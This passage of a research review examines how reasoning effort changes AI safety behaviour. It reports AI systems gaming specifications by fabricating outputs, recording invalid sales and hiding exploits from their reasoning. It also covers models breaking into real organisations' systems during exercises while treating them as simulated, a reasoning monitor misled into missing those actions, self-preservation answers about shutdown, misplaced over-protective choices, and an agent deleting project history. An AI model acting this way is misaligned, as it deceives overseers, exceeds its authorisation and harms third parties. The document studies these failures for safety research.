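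A small follow-up suggests otherwise. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the profit objective raised dismissals by about 20 points at low and default effort but by only 3 at high effort. This suggests that the bias comes from a shallow judgment that deeper reasoning can override. Three models that had resisted the objective in the main study resisted it at every effort level.

The follow-up used only 10 trials per cell. Comparing 10 trials with 10 can't produce a 3-point difference, so the figures probably pool the three documents, with 30 trials on each side. Each effect would then have a standard error of up to 13 points, and the 17-point difference between the two effects would have a standard error of up to 18 points, so the drop could easily be chance. According to So, the other outcomes also improved at high effort, but they came from the same trials and add little independent evidence.

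If both results are real, the prompts may explain why they differ. The HireWatch policy memo told the model to act unlawfully. So's prompt never told it to dismiss a risk, and it included company policies, one of which called for alerting the board to safety trends that suggest systemic risk. A model that thought for longer would have had more chance to weigh that policy against the coordinator's reassurance. Longer thinking would then make a model follow its written instructions more closely in both experiments, but those instructions were unlawful in HireWatch and cautious in So's experiment. Neither study tested this explanation.

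The studies also varied thinking over different ranges. In HireWatch, violations increased most clearly between no thinking and low effort, while So's decrease came between low and high effort. Violations might rise with a little thinking and fall with more, as attack success did when an attacker asked o1-mini for the correct answer multiplied by seven. Gemini's results under the policy memo fit that pattern, but Sonnet's don't. The models differ too, and o4-mini comes from a series that OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules.

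### Evidence that the model never looks at

Longer reasoning can't make up for evidence the model chose not to read. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) had four models decide whether to check for safety problems before launching a system. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. In a set of 50 scenarios, all four models always checked when checking didn't reduce their score. When checking took away 60 points, Opus 4.8 checked 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 33%, Sonnet 4.6 32% and o3 18%.

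The models nearly always justified these choices by weighing expected gains against losses. Their decisions don't fit that calculation well. Let p be the chance of a problem, and suppose that an undiscovered problem always makes the launch fail. The expected scores are

launch without checking: 100(1 − p) − 150p

check first, at a cost of c: 100(1 − p) − c

because a model that finds a problem can cancel. Checking is better when 150p > c. At a cost of 60 points, that means a chance of more than 40%, and at lower costs the threshold is lower still. Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped the check and raised the stated chance to 70%. Only 9% of o3's decisions changed, 19% of GPT-5.5's, 30% of Sonnet's and 66% of Opus's. Some of the problems were too minor to sink a launch, so a few of those refusals to check may have been sensible. But Sonnet mentioned the higher chance in over 90%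 of its new explanations and usually skipped the check anyway.

The explanations were short, and Tafveez didn't vary how long the models thought. Still, if a model's stated calculation has so little effect on its decision, writing out more of it may not improve the decision.

### Flaws in the task itself

Models also find loopholes without pressure from an attacker or employer. In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, a model does something its developer or user didn't intend because that behavior scores well. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight tests of this. In one, an agent must complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The grading script checks only that each answer has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and invented a summary of an article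 that didn't exist. In another test, the model can reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expected more thinking to give models a chance to reconsider if they exploit flaws on impulse, but to lead to more exploitation if they find flaws by reasoning.

All six models tested at two effort levels exploited flaws more often at high effort than at low. For the models with token budgets, high effort meant 16,000 tokens and low effort meant 2,480. The error bars overlapped for three of the six. If effort made no difference and the models' results were independent, the probability that all six would rise is 1/2⁶, or about 1.6%. The results aren't fully independent, though, because the models faced the same tests. The average effect is probably real but small.

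The effect of longer reasoning also varies by task. For every model, more thinking reduced exploitation in at least one test. In the sales test, higher reasoning effort made the Claude models cheat less but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheat more. The two Claude models' average exploitation rates were highest, or tied for highest, with no thinking, so answering without deliberation also seems to contribute to exploitation.

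Training to reason had a larger effect. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the exploitation rate by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model. The average rise was 301% on coding tests and 43% on the others. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this happens because training rewards only a correct final answer. Under such a reward, guessing and checking always beats giving up, and the reward doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a proper solution.

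More effort may lead to more exploitation because the model does more. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) measured how much more agents did on a legitimate task, improving the way other models learn. Between the lowest and highest effort settings, the median number of evaluations an agent ran rose from 4 to 16, and the share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm itself rose from 8% to 64%. If each attempt at a task had a 5% chance of exposing a flaw in the scoring, an agent would come across one 19% of the time in 4 attempts and 56% of the time in 16, even if it were no more inclined to cheat. This might also explain why GPT-5.6-sol looked up official solutions far more often at extra high effort in Sun and colleagues' tests.

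Task difficulty can confound comparisons of long and short traces here too. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) made three puzzle games harder in steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most models cheated more at each step. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the reasoning effort themselves.

Clearer rules changed models' behavior more reliably than changes in reasoning effort did. When the prompt told models not to use the exploit, exploitation fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already rarely cheated. It fell almost to zero in the sales test but changed much less in the coding tests. In the test with the empty file, telling models to skip any task they couldn't solve brought fabrication below 3% for every model but Grok, which fell to 7%. Developers can't write such specific rules for flaws they haven't found, so these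 results probably overstate how well clear instructions would work in practice.

Reading the reasoning traces won't reliably reveal this behaviour. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that a model submitted code containing an exploit, but its reasoning either didn't mention the exploit or presented it as legitimate, even though the model could recognise it as reward hacking.

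### Evidence that a simulation was real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. No prompt stated which systems were in scope. The models therefore had unclear limits and a false account of their surroundings, as well as a task that gave them a reason to keep going. (The incident during the UK AI Security Institute's tests was a separate case.)

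Anthropic first thought the models sincerely mistook real systems for simulated ones. It later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards continuing. To test this for Mythos 5, Anthropic showed each result from the incident separately to other copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly said that a result came from a real system for only about 1% of them, and described 72% as part of the simulation.

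Mythos 5's reasoning about whether the systems were real also had little influence on what it did. Just before the model committed to a harmful plan, Anthropic edited the record to add signs that the systems were real. The share of traces acknowledging that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the edits. It abandoned that approach only after an unmistakable statement that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

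An internal Anthropic research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was reaching a complete replica. In its reasoning, the model treated 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, whereas another copy that saw each piece in isolation put the figure at 66%. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

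Unlike Mythos 5, this model behaved differently depending on whether it concluded that the setting was real. It eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when its thinking began with a statement that the setting was real, and never did when the statement called the setting a simulation.

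Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, partly because the name matched, and worked for hours without checking whether it had permission. In replays, it questioned this only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, however, it acknowledged every time that it had no permission. Adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced how often it engaged the target from 69% of runs to 23%, while more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference.

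Long deliberation can end in the wrong answer, as it did when the research model used 50,000 tokens, but this doesn't show that the length caused the error. Anthropic didn't vary how long any of the models thought, and a shorter deliberation might have reached the same conclusion. Anthropic also found the incidents by searching for runs in which models had entered real systems, so a model that thought at length, realised where it was and stopped in time would not appear among them.

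Reasoning at length is also different from working for many turns. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest thing it had read, but 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity builds momentum. An agent could build that momentum over many turns while thinking very little at each one.

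Newer models did better in simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the setting was fake, which was true in these tests. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but more alignment training reduced it.

The bias also affected a safeguard that reads the model's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the reasoning trace led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the trace and showed the monitor only the messages, the actions and their results, it flagged about half of the actions.

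## How behaviour changes from low to high reasoning effort

To find out whether Anthropic's research model would have done better with fewer than 50,000 tokens of thinking, someone would have to run it on the same task at several effort settings. The three positions predict different results. If thinking mainly helps a model apply its rules, safe behaviour should become more common as effort rises, and if thinking mainly produces excuses, it should become rarer. If the prompt has largely settled the decision, effort should hardly matter.

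### Four possible curves

A toy model shows how these effects could combine. Suppose a model thinks in blocks of equal length. Each block has a chance b of revealing a problem that the model hasn't yet noticed, and a chance c of doing damage, for example by turning up an excuse. The model behaves safely if it has noticed the problem and no block has done damage. After n blocks, the chance of that is

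S(n) = [1 − (1 − b)ⁿ] · (1 − c)ⁿ

If b is 0.02 and c is zero, each of the first few blocks adds almost two percentage points, so safety appears to rise steadily. If b is 0.3 and c is still zero, safety rises with diminishing returns, reaching 30% after one block, 76% after four and 94% after eight. If b is 0.3 and c is 0.05, safety peaks at 65% after six blocks, then falls to 53% after twelve and 44% after sixteen. The fourth possibility is a flat line, which would occur if the model's decision were fixed before the first block.

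A study that tests only a few settings covers only part of the curve. In the third case, three researchers could test the same model and reach different conclusions. One who tried one, two and four blocks would see safety more than double. Another who tried six, twelve and sixteen would report inverse scaling, where results get worse as thinking increases. A third who compared four blocks with eight would get 62% and 63% and conclude that thinking makes no difference.

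OpenAI's o1 models mostly became harder to attack as they thought longer, but at a given setting they did worse when their reasoning was unusually long. Later studies have found each of the other patterns of change in safety with reasoning effort.

### Harm that the model has to piece together

The clearest gain in a refusal task comes from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, which split each of 100 harmful requests into two, three or four fragments and hid them in up to 64,000 tokens of text from old books. Every prompt ended with the same neutral instruction to describe the complete procedure. In the hardest version, the model had to infer a missing idea to connect the fragments.

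When the researchers put the whole request in one place, 15 models responded safely an average of 95% of the time, even in the longest texts, but the average fell to 42% when they split the request up. Difficulty in assembling the pieces doesn't explain the drop, because gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, worked out the objective in 95% to 100% of cases when the researchers split harmless procedures in the same way.

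The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave safe responses 27.0% of the time at low effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. The average gain was smaller from medium to high, but extra effort kept helping where the task was still hard for the model. In the 64,000-token texts, safe responses rose from 40% at medium effort to 63% at high. With no surrounding text, they rose only from 91% to 92%, since the model had little left to gain.

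The researchers also classified what went wrong in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces, using 900 responses in total with 16,000-token texts.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe response | Didn't recognise the harm | Answered with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

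How much these returns diminish depends on how one measures effort. Each extra thousand characters went with a gain of about 32 points between low and medium effort, but only 8 between medium and high. However, the first step multiplied the length by six and the second only doubled it, so the gains per doubling were closer, at about 20 and 16 points. Returns therefore fall quickly for a user who pays by the token, although the results form a nearly straight line when plotted against length on a logarithmic scale.

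The fall in unrecognised harm is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it seems. The three outcomes in the table add up to about 100%, so when safe responses rise by 69 points, the two kinds of failure must together fall by about as much. The share of unsafe responses that failed to recognise the harm is more informative. It was 78% at low effort, 55% at medium and 57% at high. So recognition seems to have improved most between low and medium effort, and after that both kinds of failure fell at about the same rate.

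Even this evidence is only observational, as the researchers acknowledge. They changed the effort level, so they can say that it raised the safe rate, but they didn't separately change whether the model recognised the harm. More effort may also have made the model recall its safety rules more often or answer in a different style, and a longer trace has more room to mention harm whether or not the mention affects the answer. An experiment like Yong and Bach's, which rewrote single sentences in a trace, would be a better test.

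A language model graded each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only a 5 as unsafe, so some of the "safe" responses may have given partial help. The effort comparison also used only harmful objectives, so it doesn't show how much of the gain is greater caution. Some of it could well be, because the same study found a large increase in wrongful refusals when it tested two safety-trained versions of R1-7B. SafePath raised safe responses to the split-up requests from 34% to 82%, but it also raised wrongful refusals on XSTest from 1.6% to 41.2%.

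Both gpt-oss models had been trained to reason about safety rules. The study didn't vary reasoning effort on a model without that training, so it can't show whether more reasoning would help such a model behave more safely.

### Willingness to be switched off

Gema and colleagues found the opposite trend in one model's answers about its own future. They used multiple-choice questions that other researchers had written to detect worrying tendencies in AI systems. One set, Survival Instinct, has 953 questions. In one of them, the developers say they have built a better assistant and will unplug the model, and the model chooses whether or not it is okay with that.

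As reasoning grew longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 71% to 72% for DeepSeek R1. With thinking off, Sonnet 4 tended to say that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, it often said it was reluctant to stop interacting with people and helping them, while doubting whether the feeling was real.

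The researchers focused on this set because its trends were clear. The selection doesn't cast doubt on the result for Sonnet 4, because a 13-point drop across so many questions is much too large to be chance. But it limits how far one can generalise, since most of the other safety questions gave flat or noisy trends and Sonnet 4 was the only model with a consistent decline on this set. On questions about accepting correction, several models gave worse answers when thinking was first turned on, but further thinking changed little.

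The way the researchers lengthened the reasoning may have contributed. Their instructions told each model, partly in capital letters, that it must use all of its thinking tokens. A model that has to write thousands of words about a two-option question may raise doubts about its first answer, as most people would. On counting problems, Claude models also got worse with longer budgets when the prompt said they needn't use the whole budget, so the instruction can't explain every decline of this kind. But that check didn't cover the questions about being switched off.

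These answers are also a doubtful measure of safety. Choosing "not okay" doesn't disable an off switch, and a model that flatly denies having preferences may only be repeating a phrase from its training. In Macar's blackmail experiments, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone. The answers still matter somewhat, because if an agent says it would rather keep running, that is a reason to test what it does when someone tries to stop it. A developer who asked only with thinking off would have had less reason to run that test.

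### Fixing on the wrong detail

The same study suggests a more general reason why long reasoning could go wrong. In one task, the question is how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but the prompt also includes several irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. In the traces, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant numbers, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

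In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Opus 4 initially relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were plausible but much less useful predictors. Including a few worked examples in the prompt corrected this.

This habit could hurt when a safety decision depends on one important fact among many harmless ones. For example, a request for a poison recipe inside a long story about a novelist gives the model many other details to consider. But more effort helped in the long-context study, where models had to find a few fragments in a whole book. One possible explanation, which neither study tested, is that the fragments were the only material related to the final instruction, while the puzzles contained distractors that looked like part of the problem.

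The results of these experiments also depended on how the researchers varied reasoning length. On logic puzzles, the three Claude models and o3-mini became more accurate when the researchers asked for more reasoning. When the researchers let the models choose their own length and compared several answers to the same puzzle, the longer answers were less accurate for all nine models. Long traces often contained repeated guessing and second-guessing. Because a model writes more when it gets stuck, a user who saw only the second comparison might lower the effort and make the answers worse.

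### Protecting someone who isn't in danger

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of misplaced caution. Its benchmark, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts in which a model must choose which of two things to deal with first. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-reader falls in beside it. Only the e-reader is at risk, but models often choose to move the dog first, on the principle that living things come before property.

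This test is closer to a test of over-refusal than of refusing harmful requests, because the model applies a good rule to a case that doesn't call for it. Four human raters chose the object every time, but their agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers had already screened the scenes by asking five other people, among other things, whether they would deal with the object first.

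The table gives the share of responses that put the safe person or animal first. Each model answered each prompt four times.

| Model | Lowest setting | Settings in between | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1% (none) | 6.4%, 3.7%, 2.5%, 3.2% | 2.5% (max) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.1% (off) | 8.6%, 6.6% | 7.2% (max) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.5% (low) | 12.0% | 6.0% (max) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.9% (low) | 9.0% | 5.3% (max) |
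| MiniMax M3 | 44.2% (off) | 46.3% | 5.1% (adaptive) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.1% (reduced) | – | 7.5% (default) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.8% (off) | – | 27.5% (on) |
| dots3-note-prev | 32.0% (off) | – | 18.1% (on) |

Seven of the eight models made this choice less often at their highest setting than at their lowest, and Sonnet 5 hardly changed. The curves have different shapes. GPT-5.6 Sol made most of its improvement when reasoning was first turned on, whereas MiniMax M3 didn't improve at its low setting but improved a great deal at the next one. GLM and Kimi improved at every step. Li and colleagues conclude that there is no universal trend, which is right about the shape of the curves but slightly understates how consistent their direction is.

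Longer reasoning could instead have made models choose the safe subject more often, because it gives them more chances to write a sentence that puts protecting people or animals above property. When the researchers inserted such a sentence into a model's reasoning, the model chose the safe subject 19 to 38 points more often. In most models, however, longer reasoning apparently improved the comparison of risks by enough to outweigh this effect.

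Thinking made Qwen3.5-27B better across the whole benchmark but worse on some of the scenes that models found hardest. On eight scenes where models were especially likely to choose the safe subject, the researchers first asked it how much danger each side faced, then asked for a decision. With thinking on, it always judged the risks correctly but still chose the safe subject 58% of the time. With thinking off, it did so in 23% of the conversations where it had judged the risks correctly. Cutting its reasoning off after 64 to 256 tokens reduced the rate from 66% to between 28% and 38%. These figures come from only eight scenes, chosen because models did badly on them, but they fit the idea that reasoning can lead a model away from a correct judgment.

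The overall trend is harder to call a safety gain because the comparison across effort levels covers only scenes where the person or animal was safe. The researchers also wrote scenes where the subject was in danger, such as a cat falling from a high balcony, and the models nearly always put the cat first at their lowest effort settings. If more effort also made a model slower to protect someone at risk, the lower rates in the table would include some of that harm.

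### When the world doesn't wait

In all these tests, the situation stays the same while the model thinks. In *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), it keeps changing. An agent delivers packages through a simulated city, using pavements and crossings, while pedestrians and vehicles move around it. The agent sees a picture and picks one of 16 actions, such as walking two metres or waiting one second. If it takes 20 seconds to decide, the pedestrians and vehicles keep moving for those 20 seconds.

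Eight models each completed the same 36 crowded routes at three effort settings. The table gives collisions per delivery and, in brackets, those that happened while the agent was moving. The rest happened while it was still deciding.

| Model | Lower effort | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.0 (3.3) | 29.8 (8.0) | 51.8 (17.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8 (7.5) | 28.2 (3.6) | 31.5 (2.5) |
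| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.3 (6.0) | 18.9 (5.4) | 64.9 (4.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.2 (24.3) | 20.9 (8.9) | 46.6 (1.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.6 (2.7) | 33.0 (5.5) | 81.2 (8.2) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.2 (4.5) | 71.0 (7.6) | 80.5 (5.6) |
| Inkling | 29.8 (12.4) | 36.6 (2.4) | 49.4 (5.3) |
| Grok 4.6 | 37.8 (9.7) | 78.4 (5.8) | 90.1 (2.2) |

No model had its fewest collisions at the highest reasoning effort. Sol, Fable and Sonnet had their fewest at a middle setting, and the other five at the lowest.

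Slower decisions weren't always worse. Collisions during movement (the numbers in brackets) fell at each step up in effort for Sol, Fable, Sonnet and Grok, and Sonnet's fell from 24.3 to 1.8. But the added collisions while the models were deciding outweighed this reduction. At its middle setting, Fable took 5.8 seconds per decision and made about 56 decisions per delivery, so it spent around five and a half minutes thinking. At its highest setting, it took 51.9 seconds per decision and spent about 45 minutes thinking, and collisions during those pauses rose from 13.6 to 60.7.

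This can make behaviour improve and then worsen as reasoning effort rises, even when the reasoning contains no excuses or distractions. In the toy model, c is now the chance that someone walks into the agent during a block of thinking, which exists even if every thought is correct. The instructions warned the models that thinking for longer would expose them more to moving obstacles, but most of them still took far longer to decide at the highest settings.

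GPT-6 Astra and Gemini are exceptions. As effort rose, they also hit more things while moving, which delay alone may not explain. This is perhaps partly because they based each action on an older picture of the city. Testing the same effort levels with the city paused while the models think would separate the effects of stale information from those of poor judgment. Xu and colleagues paused the city in another experiment, using the models' default settings, and average collisions fell from 40.7 to 3.3.

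The totals probably exaggerate the danger. Most of the added collisions were pedestrians touching an agent that was standing still, and one long contact could count several times. Vehicle collisions, which ended the delivery, fell slightly across all the models, from 17 at default effort to 14 at higher effort. Small differences also mean little. In a repeat test on eight routes with different random pedestrians, Inkling's average varied by about 10 collisions, though Sol's varied by only about 2.

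A real delivery robot would presumably have a fast controller to move it out of the way while the language model reasons. Training also reduced collisions without making the model faster. On easier routes with a fixed three-second delay, a small Qwen model had 17.8 collisions per 100 metres when it followed instructions alone and 2.0 after reinforcement learning.

### Whether the findings on open models carry over

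As its reasoning effort rose, GPT-5.6 Sol, a current frontier model, changed in different ways on different tests. Its misplaced rescues fell and then levelled off, while its collisions fell and then rose slightly. The sharpest change for the worse was that it looked up the official solutions to coding tasks far more often. After Sun and colleagues removed the project history that contained the solutions and blocked most internet access, Sol still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra high effort, though every attempt failed.

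Claude Sonnet 5 also showed no consistent trend. Its misplaced rescues didn't change with reasoning effort, its collisions were lowest at the middle setting, and in Anthropic's prompt injection tests, thinking clearly helped only when the model was operating a computer. Results under pressure from an employer or a profit target were also mixed, and thinking made some models more likely to follow an unlawful company policy.

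Turning thinking on made R1 models fail about half the time on requests that they had almost always refused without it. This was the most alarming result from the open models, but it doesn't appear to hold generally. Among the frontier models tested with thinking on and off, only Grok 4.3 came close to a change this large. Its refusals of requests to take power from others fell by 41 points, though some of those requests were debatable. GPT-5.6-terra barely changed on the same requests. We would expect this difference if safety training matters more than thinking does, although developers' training data and model sizes also differ.

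Longer thinking generally made the open models Wu and colleagues tested more resistant to prompt injection. In Anthropic's tests of recent Claude models, however, turning thinking on helped about as often as it hurt. Anthropic didn't compare effort levels in those tests.

Several of the largest changes in behaviour happen when a model goes from no thinking to a little. Sol made 86% of its total improvement on ProtectionBench between "none" and "low", and the remaining four steps together added less than four points. On Gema and colleagues' questions about accepting correction, scores fell early and then levelled off. Thinking is always on in Anthropic's newest models, so users can no longer choose the setting where behaviour differs most. They can choose only between the higher settings, where the effects tend to be smaller and less predictable. The main exception is the long-context study,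 in which high effort still gave a substantial gain over medium.

A model can also do worse on some tasks at a higher setting even when its average improves. On 89 terminal tasks, Sun and colleagues found that raising Sol's effort from high to extra high led it to solve five tasks it had previously failed, but fail eight it had previously solved. Each task ran once, and repeated runs in another test suggested that chance alone would produce about as many reversals. Such reversals still matter to someone relying on a single run. In one of these tasks, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software project, and it passed at a lower setting. At maximum effort it did more checking, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that it should have kept.

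For coding, Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the first attempt fails a test. This approach matched or beat always using the highest effort on every benchmark they tried. It is much less useful for safety, because there is often no reliable test to run, and the model may already have given a harmful answer or deleted a file by the time someone notices.
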